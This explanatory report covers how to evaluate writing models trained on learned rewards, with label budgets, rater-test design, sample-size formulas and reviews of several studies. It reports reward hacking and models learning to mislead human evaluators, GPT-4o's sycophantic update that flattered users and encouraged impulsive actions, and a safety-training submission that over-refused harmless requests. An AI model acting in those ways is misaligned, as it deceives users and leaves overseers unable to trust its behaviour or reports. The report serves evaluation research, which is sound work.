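After one round, the writer scored above the human text on the rubrics it had trained on, but it had not improved on the third set. It scored low on the second set partly because the researchers had built those rubrics to expose its faults. The gain from 8.4 to 9.6 is the best evidence for updating the rubrics.

The researchers only briefly tried training the writer and the rubric generator at the same time. The generator earned reward for widening the gap between human stories and the current writer's, while the writer earned reward for scoring well on the generator's rubrics. The story score rose from 2.8 to 6.0. Training them separately raised the score to 8.2, but that writer had trained on the rubrics used for the test, so the comparison favours separate training.

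The learned rubrics also missed a large change in style. The average sentence in the writer's stories grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a reward for matching simple statistics of human prose, computed by a program, brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score.

The human evaluation is small. In blind comparisons with the untrained Qwen model, the researchers preferred the trained model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. This is reasonable evidence that training improved the model's writing, although the researchers had a stake in the result. They did not compare its writing with the human originals or with stronger models, so the claim that it outscored every frontier model relies on GPT-5.6's judgements.

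Expert texts also cannot fully replace new judgements, because the method always labels the human version as better. If the policy writes a better passage than the human one, the rubric generator learns to penalise whatever makes it different.

### A label budget

Ye and Benton's smallest story setting gives a starting point for a budget. It needs 3,000 judgements to fit the first reward and 1,500 for each update, or 7,500 with three updates. A developer also has to check the policy and test the final result. This plan covers 2,000 training steps, with an update after every 500:

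| Use | Expert judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the first reward | 3,000 | 33% |
| Three updates of 1,500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| Checks of 100 outputs, at the start and every 250 steps | 900 | 10% |
| Final test | 600 | 7% |
| Total | 9,000 | 100% |

If a person needs ten minutes to read a story and write comments, the plan takes 1,500 hours, which is most of a year's work for one expert. Direct training would take about 25,000 hours, because Ye and Benton's ratios imply roughly 150,000 judgements.

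A check of 100 stories can detect only fairly large changes. If scores vary between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two checks has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a fall of less than about 3 points could be chance. Checks of 200 stories would lower that threshold to about 2 points but require another 900 judgements. Neither size is enough for the advantage correlation, which took around 1,000 samples to measure cleanly.

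Updating by rubric reverses the proportions. Each new rubric needs only ten graded examples, and Ye and Benton spent most of their judgements on checking the policy and choosing between rubrics. The judgements used to choose a rubric are also part of the update. If 20 rubrics were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it was.

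The checking set should be kept out of the update because a reward usually agrees better with judgements it has learned from. Suppose an updated reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the expert's judgements on stories from its training data and 0.5 on new ones. A developer who tested it on the training stories would trust it for too long. Adding a check's 100 judgements to an update of 1,500 increases the data by less than 7%, which is too little to justify losing an independent test.

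Ye and Benton reused their checks by adding them to the pool of graded outputs used for later rubric updates. This probably had little effect on their decisions to stop, since the expert scored fresh outputs at each check. However, they chose story rubrics using prompts from the evaluation set, so the reported gains from rubrics may be slightly too high. Developers can avoid this by reserving prompts for the checks before training starts. They should also give some of the checks to a second expert from the chosen group, because with only one expert they cannot tell whether the policy has learned that person's private tastes.

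## Testing the trained model with human raters

Experts who check the policy during training help a developer decide when to stop. Their judgements aren't a reliable measure of the finished model's quality, because those judgements have already influenced the reward and the choice of checkpoint. The final test needs raters and prompts that played no part in training, and it should compare the trained model directly with the model it started from.

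### Designing the comparison

The prompts should resemble what users will ask for, and the developer should not have used them to train either model or to choose a checkpoint. Both models write one response to each prompt with the same sampling settings. If the developer discards weak responses before raters see them, the result no longer reflects what a user would get.

The raters should come from the group whose judgement the developer wanted to predict, but none of them should have labelled the reward model's training data. If one labeller always favoured stories with a twist, the policy may have learned to supply twists, and that labeller would probably overrate its stories. The developer can still show the same pairs to a few of the original labellers. If the policy's win rate is much higher among them than among the new raters, that would suggest it has learned tastes particular to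 the original labellers.

Raters should not know which model wrote which response, and the order of the responses should be random. If raters pick the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a developer who always puts the trained model's response first will measure a 60% win rate even if training achieved nothing. Randomizing the order would bring that rate back to 50%.

Training often makes responses longer or adds headings and bullet points, so the developer should record the length and format of every response. A simple regression then estimates how far the preference depends on length:

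log odds that the trained model wins = a + b × log(its length / the other response's length)

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and a alone determines the win rate. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the trained model wins 55% of the time at equal length and 60% when its responses are 1.5 times as long. The extra five points may reflect a bias towards length, or the extra words may be worth reading. Reporting both figures lets readers decide whether to count the difference as a real gain.

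A test should report results for experts and lay readers separately. Suppose it has the same mix as the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, with 28 experts and 516 general readers. If the experts chose the AI text 30% of the time and the general readers chose it 60% of the time, the average over all readers would be 58%, which would hide the experts' objection. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference in that study, so a developer has to measure the gap between the groups again after training.

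Some raters should also read many outputs from the same model to check whether the outputs are too similar. Each could read 20 stories from each model and say which collection they would rather keep reading. This takes much more reading for each verdict. With 30 raters and a 70% preference for one collection, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so this part of the test will detect only large differences.

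Before collecting any verdicts, the developer should write down the main question, the number of comparisons, how ties will be counted and the reasons a rater may be excluded. Asking many questions and reporting only the best result makes a false finding more likely. With seven independent questions, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%.

### How many comparisons a test needs

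The sample size depends on the smallest improvement that the developer wants to detect. For independent comparisons without ties, the usual formula is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the win rate if the models are equally good, which is 0.5, and p₁ is the win rate to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a true win rate of p₁ four times out of five. Detecting 55% takes 783 comparisons, and detecting 60% takes 194. The label budget above has 600 judgements for the final test, which would detect about 56% if the developer used them all for independent comparisons.

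Several judgements of the same prompt are not independent, because one model may simply have written a better story for it. The required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 783 becomes 1,488.

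| Judgements per prompt | Correlation | Judgements needed to detect 55% | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 940 | 314 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,488 | 149 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1,645 | 549 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 4,659 | 466 |

When raters see the same pair of responses, the correlation is close to kappa. The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had a kappa of 0.08, so 0.1 is a reasonable assumption for a similar group. The expert readers agreed more closely, so a second expert's verdict on the same pair adds less information. A developer with limited expert time should usually have one expert judge each pair and use more prompts. Having more than one expert judge a small share of the pairs is enough to measure agreement.

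The formula also leaves out differences between raters. Suppose raters' individual win rates for the trained model vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An average over three raters has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, however many pairs they compare. With 30 raters, that part of the error falls to 0.9 points.

### Four studies of trained models

Four recent studies trained models on learned rewards for writing or design and then asked people to judge the results. The studies used quite different rewards.

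Li, Lei and colleagues (*Rewarding Creativity*, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model at Alibaba to continue stories from an outline and character profiles. Their reward, GenRM, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compares two continuations. Professional screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs for it, and several language models labelled others, which were used when the models agreed. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so the share of human labels is unclear. To score a group of stories, the researchers picked one at random as a reference, then gave +1 to each story that GenRM preferred to it and −1 to the others.

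*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used no human labels. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, compared every pair among eight stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's score on each criterion was the share of its comparisons that it won. A new criterion was added every 100 steps, up to 13, to change the target before the policy could exploit it. The newest criterion counted for half of the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half. With five criteria, a story that won six of seven comparisons on the newest and three of seven on each of the others would receive a reward of 0.64.

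In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer general questions and follow written instructions. Their reward model, PrefBERT, has only 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a response, and predicts the response's rating from 1 to 5.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained AesCoder to write code for web pages. GPT-5's score for a screenshot of the page had 80% of the weight in the reward, a syntax check had 10%, and a GPT-4o agent's test of up to three buttons or other page elements had 10%.

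| Reward or model | Compared with | Human raters | Human result | Model-judge result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM | The model before reinforcement learning | Number and background not stated, 300 prompts | 72.4% wins, 10.1% ties | None |
| Rubric curriculum | Starting model | Three professionals with creative writing experience, 500 pairs | 70.5% wins | 59.2% to 73.9% wins |
| PrefBERT | Starting model | Four of the researchers, 150 prompts | 3.36 against 3.21 out of 5 | 3.98 against 3.59 out of 5 |
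| AesCoder-4B | For people, four other models; for the judge, its starting model | Ten academics, 100 test cases | Over 55% wins against two models, near 50% against two others | 81.9 against 73.3 out of 100 |

The human evidence of improvement is strongest for the two story models. Motwani and colleagues hid the models' identities and randomised the order. Their three annotators judged the same pairs, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.55, so the 1,500 judgements carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. That gives the 70.5% win rate a margin of error of about three points, which doesn't account for differences between these annotators and other readers. They found no significant difference in win rate between longer and shorter stories, but a test of this size could miss a difference of several points.

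Li, Lei and colleagues don't state how many people judged each prompt or whether the raters knew which model wrote each story. Their 72.4% win rate isn't directly comparable with the 70.5%, because their raters could declare a tie. Counting each tie as half a win would raise it to 77.5%. The trained model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%. Even with a single judgement per prompt, that lead would be too large to be due to chance. But the model had been trained on the same task, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of writing. The researchers also collected ratings from 1 to 12 for coherence, creativity and engagement, but they report only the win rates.

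PrefBERT's gain is less certain. Its overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6, so some figures must be wrong. Averaging the three datasets equally would give 3.55, compared with 3.27 for the starting model. Several overall percentages in the same results could come from 82 ratings but not from 150, so raters may have scored only about half of the 150 prompts. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of two models with 82 ratings each has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, and the reported gain of 0.15 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

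Human raters never compared AesCoder with its starting model, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether training helped. AesCoder-4B won more than 55% of comparisons with GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and about half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is a good result for a model of four billion parameters, but much of it may come from earlier fine-tuning on 358,000 examples. On the model-judged benchmark, that fine-tuning raised the score from 73.3 to 78.1, and reinforcement learning added another 3.8 points.

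### Whether the reward made the difference

A developer choosing between rewards needs to compare models trained with each, because beating the starting model shows only that training helped. In the clearest human test, Li, Lei and colleagues trained two models with the same optimisation method, one using GenRM as the reward and the other using a Bradley–Terry model. Human raters preferred the GenRM version 62.7% of the time.

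GenRM was also the more accurate of the two rewards. On 500 held-out pairs labelled by screenwriters, it chose the preferred story 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 without special training. In this case, the reward with the 14-point advantage in accuracy also led to better finished stories. However, two rewards are too few to establish a general relationship, and the Bradley–Terry model is a weak baseline because its accuracy is not far above chance.

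Motwani and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary rubric training, but only language models judged the results. GPT-5.2 preferred the curriculum model's stories 71.4% of the time over those from a model trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric. The curriculum may have contributed little to this advantage. A version that used pairwise comparisons without a curriculum beat the starting model 69.6% of the time, close to the full method's 73.9%, and scored slightly higher than the full method on another writing benchmark. Human raters confirmed that the full method improved on the starting model, but they did not compare adding criteria gradually with using them all at once.

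None of the four studies reports separate results for expert and lay readers. The annotators who read 500 stories from the curriculum model could have judged whether the stories became repetitive, but the study asked them only about individual pairs. The study reports that the policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next word is, and a model can keep varying its words while telling much the same story.

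### Where people and model judges disagreed

Li, Chang and colleagues also trained a model with GRM-Llama-3B, an existing scalar reward model. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers 3.99 out of 5, the highest score among the trained models and up from 3.59 for the starting model. The human raters gave them 2.55, down from 3.21. A developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have chosen a model that the human raters liked less than the starting model.

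Length accounts for much of the disagreement. The model's answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model and 258 for the PrefBERT model. By step 60 of training, its answers were reaching the 1,024-token limit, so some may have been cut off. The raters complained that its answers were wordy and incomplete.

Formatting may have helped the PrefBERT model in turn. About 81% of its answers used structured formatting, compared with 29% for the starting model, and the raters often found such answers easier to read. The study hid the models' names, but the raters were researchers on the project and could probably recognise a 710-word answer or a familiar layout. Outside raters would reduce this risk because they would not know which style belonged to the new method.

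Model judges agreed more closely with people about the curriculum model. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 all preferred its stories to the starting model's. Claude chose them least often, in 59.2% of comparisons, and gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the starting model's stories, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100. Whether a model appears to have improved can therefore depend on whether the judge compares stories directly or scores them with a rubric.

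AesCoder's benchmark is a weaker check because the same GPT-based agents that supplied the reward also scored the finished pages. Xiao and colleagues defend these scores by comparing GPT's verdicts with those of ten academics on 200 pairs of pages. GPT agreed with the humans 80.9% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 68.7% of the time. With that much disagreement, no judge could match individual raters more than about 82% of the time, so GPT would have had to pick the most popular answer on almost every pair to reach 80.9%. That figure would be easier to reach if the researchers compared GPT with the majority vote. Either way, the pages came from ten other models, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT agrees with humans about pages from a policy trained on its rewards.

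### When raters approve of wrong answers

Human ratings can also be misleading, especially when raters cannot check what they read. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly both before and after training. Before training, raters approve of 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. After training, they approve of 85% of its correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so overall approval rises to 75% because the model has become more convincing, even though it is no more accurate.

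*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at two tasks with known answers. It concluded that ordinary training could cause this without anyone intending it. The tasks were QuALITY, in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and APPS, in which it wrote computer programs.

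A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults in the setup. On QuALITY, the reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore couldn't determine which answer was correct and could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

The policy also didn't see most of the story, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. When the critics reran the training, each model learned to give the same answer, "A" or "B", almost every time. A policy that can't find the right answer can still earn more reward by inventing better support for a guess.

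The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code that human evaluators found harder to check, but they did not test this.

They retrained a model on QuALITY, using a general reward model based on human preferences. With the original setup, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, asked the model to reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original paper it went from about 52% to about 50%.

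The critics also ran a test with the new model and prompts in which they again left out or shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which contradicts the claim in the critique's summary that the original decline was due entirely to missing information. The older model or its prompts must have contributed too.

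The 2024 paper's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research had not read the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction. Limited access can be realistic to study, but the result then applies to models and judges that lack the evidence, not to training on human feedback in general.

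The critique retested only one of the paper's three combinations of task and reward, because computing costs prevented further experiments. It did not repeat the human study, so it gives no new evidence on how often people accepted wrong answers. The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in production systems that optimised for users' feedback. But they doubt that the 2024 paper shows how often it happens when paid annotators supply the feedback.

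A developer can create the same conditions by accident, for example by truncating a long source document before passing it to the reward model, or by asking raters to judge a summary without the original. The developer should therefore include some responses with known errors in the human test and report how often raters approve of them. In the example above, that rate rises from 40% to 65%, a problem that can't be seen in the overall approval rate. Stories have no correct answer, but raters can still check whether a story follows its outline and keeps its events consistent. The developer can report the results of those checks separately from the raters' preferences.

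## Judging a claim that alignment has improved

A developer who says a model is "better aligned" could mean that its proxy score has risen, that its responses agree more closely with what the chosen raters want, or that its behaviour is closer to what users and developers intend.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a developer trains a model to comment on draft stories to help writers improve. If the comments only become more encouraging, the reward and the raters' approval may both rise while the writers' next drafts are no better than before.

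Testing the claim about the proxy score requires only prompts that the policy did not train on. Testing the claim about raters requires blind verdicts from new members of the chosen group. To test the claim about intentions, the developer has to write down the intended behaviour beforehand and then measure it directly, in this case by comparing the writers' second drafts.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

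| Evidence | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Higher proxy score on held-out prompts | The policy only learned its training prompts | It learned to exploit the reward |
| On-policy calibration with the original raters | The reward overrates the policy's new responses | The original raters were the wrong people or judged too quickly |
| Reference judge from another model family | The gain depends on one judge's quirks | Both judges share a bias, for example towards length |
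| Blind preference among new raters | Language models like the change but people don't | Raters miss errors or like a style that experts reject |
| Expert assessment | Lay raters overlooked faults that a specialist can see | The responses disappoint in longer use |
| Delayed or real-use outcomes | The benefit disappears after the first impression | The model got worse at something else |
| Tests for harm elsewhere | The gain came with one of the side effects tested | It came with a side effect that nobody tested |

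The evidence further down the table usually takes more resources to collect and is more informative about intended behaviour, but it doesn't replace the rest. A blind preference test evaluates the policy but not the reward's calibration, so people may prefer the trained model even though the reward it was trained on is overconfident. In that case the model has improved, but the developer shouldn't trust the reward in another run.

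A reference judge may also be less independent than it looks. Gehrmann notes that developers often use evaluation metrics to generate training data for reward models. If a model from the judge's family labelled the reward model's training pairs, the policy may have learned that family's preferences.

### Random rewards and other controls

Even when an improvement is real, the reward may have contributed little to it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was correct. They tested it on MATH-500, 500 problems with known answers, so the results did not depend on human or model judges. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems.

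| What the reward favoured | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answers that the starting model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Responses chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Responses with any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding correct answers therefore added only 7.7 points to the gain from random rewards. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the starting model could have credited a new reward with more than 20 points of improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

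Prompting could produce a similar gain without any training. When the researchers made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%. A related post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4-point gain from a prompt unrelated to the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples.

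The Python prompt worked because the model was already better at maths when it wrote code, even though it could not run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) After training on random rewards, the model wrote code more than 90% of the time. This increase can't explain the whole gain, because writing code every time at the original accuracy would give 60.9%, and the trained model reached 70.8%.

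Random rewards shouldn't improve the model on average, because each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. This asymmetry can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed.

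Researchers still disagree about the cause and how far the effect extends beyond Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem. When the researchers trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

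*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports memorisation as the explanation and traces it to particular layers of the model. But it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it could mistake other improvements for memorisation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report that random rewards also produced gains in Llama and QwQ models, and they calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful training signal. Llama recalls MATH-500 poorly, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for its gains. However, most of their tests also used MATH-500, so the results don't show that random rewards help on new problems.

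*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that a prompt can draw out a useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. If so, random-reward training measures what a model could already nearly do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and concludes that the question is open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Even Qwen models do not always improve with a random reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor found no significant gain in their experiment.

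A developer training a story model can use the same controls, with human raters in place of the answer key:

- A random-reward run uses the same prompts and number of updates but assigns scores by chance. If raters like its stories as much as the trained model's, the learned reward contributed nothing they could detect.
- An equal-compute baseline spends the same computing time on another method, such as imitating good stories. It shows whether the reward was worth its cost.
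- A prompt-only baseline gives the starting model the best instructions the developer can write, such as to use concrete scenes and avoid stock images.
- A matched-length comparison uses pairs of stories with similar word counts, so that a preference for longer work can't produce the gain.
- Several training seeds show how much the result varies when the developer repeats the whole run.

Adding more raters doesn't make up for training with only one seed. Suppose three runs of the same method win 58%, 61% and 52% of comparisons with the starting model, each on 800 pairs. The margin of error for each run is about 3.5 points, so either of the better two would look like a clear success on its own. The average is 57%, but the variation between runs gives it a 95% interval of about 46% to 68%. The method may work, but because the interval includes 50%, these three runs aren't enough to show that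 it does so reliably.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had done well in most tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

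The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Adding a useful signal to a reward can raise a flattering answer's score above a candid one's. In an invented example, the main reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes once user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

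OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the model based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

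The A/B tests gave some evidence that users liked the responses, but OpenAI had intended the model to be useful and honest, which those tests did not measure. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might therefore have caught the problem. OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence for release was.

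OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates before release.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a broader set of tests in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. Some benchmarks used fixed rules and others used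 language models as judges, but no human raters scored the trained models' responses.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 34% but the geometric mean is 17%. Anthropic reports in its own summary of the study that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

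This number is a proxy score because the agents searched for methods that raised it. Picking the best of about 150 methods also inflates it, as the researchers acknowledge. For each failure, they therefore kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which is good evidence that the agents had not merely fitted the visible ones.

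The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which an auditor model invents difficult conversations and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in each. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the agents, the auditor and the judge all came from the same model family and could share blind spots.

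For two failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked whether methods with higher benchmark scores also did better in an audit. Petri audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the benchmark ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the top method scored 5.7. The audit therefore showed no improvement from the middle of the ranking to the top. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether this pattern is general.

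Using several benchmarks was important. In one test, agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%.

#### Side effects

The study rejected methods that significantly reduced general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following. Anthropic summarises the result as an improvement on all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the detailed results show that instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them.

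These methods passed because the test rejected a method only if its entire 95% confidence interval lay below the untrained model's interval. With 200 prompts, that required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would have required a drop of 8 to 9 points, about 1.4 times smaller, and would have flagged all five methods. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, because the trained and untrained models answered the same prompts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say in an appendix that the check can rule out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

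A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, using Petri to score the results. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6.

#### The comparisons with people and production models

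Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 85% averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. By Anthropic's account, the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. The human researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas. Both Anthropic and the study's authors therefore caution against comparing the two figures directly.

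In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimised that audit score over more than 50 attempts, so this score is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main study. An audit can also miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment of this severity.

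The study gives good evidence that the methods reduced the measured failures in small models and that the gains carried over to new tests. It did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning or whether people using the models would notice an improvement.

### Auditing a claim

Suppose a developer claims that training has made a story model better aligned with readers. The training reward is higher for the trained model's story than for the starting model's in 70% of 300 held-out pairs. A reference judge from another model family picks the trained model's story in 62% of those pairs, and lay raters pick it in 54%. Experts judge a random 100 of the pairs and pick it in 45%. Each source gives one verdict per pair it judges, and the raters don't know which model wrote which story.

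For a win rate p on n independent pairs, the approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Source of verdicts | Pairs | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 300 | 70% | 64.8–75.2% |
| Reference judge | 300 | 62% | 56.5–67.5% |
| Lay raters | 300 | 54% | 48.4–59.6% |
| Experts | 100 | 45% | 35.2–54.8% |

The training reward's 70% shows that training raised the proxy score on new prompts. The reference judge's 62% makes it unlikely that the gain comes only from flaws specific to the training reward, though both may be biased towards longer stories. Neither figure shows that people prefer the trained model.

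The lay raters' interval includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance. The interval also includes win rates of almost 60%, so the result doesn't show that training failed. The experts' result is even less certain. If their true rate of choosing the trained model were 45%, a test of 100 pairs would find a significant difference only about one time in six. The nine-point gap between experts and lay raters could also be due to chance.

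A calibrated reward could produce both the 70% reward win rate and the 54% human win rate, because a reward win rate counts every preference equally, however weak it is. Suppose the reward gives the trained model's story a 0.6 probability of winning in 70% of pairs and 0.4 in the other 30%. The predicted human win rate is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which matches the lay raters' result. The developer should calculate the average predicted probability from the saved scores. If it were 0.68, the reward would be overconfident about these stories.

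For now, the developer can say that the trained model scores higher on its reward and that another language model prefers its stories. The results don't establish that human readers prefer them too. They also can't show how much the reward contributed, because the developer ran no control.

The next test should be a larger blind comparison by experts, because they may prefer the old model, which would change the decision to release the new one. The test needs about 783 new prompts, with one verdict for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 45%. Thirty experts could judge about 26 pairs each, which would take about 130 hours in total at ten minutes a pair. If the win rate were again 45%, its confidence interval would be about 41.5% to 48.5%, and the developer would have to drop the claim of improvement for expert readers, regardless of the reward scores and the reference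 judge's verdicts.
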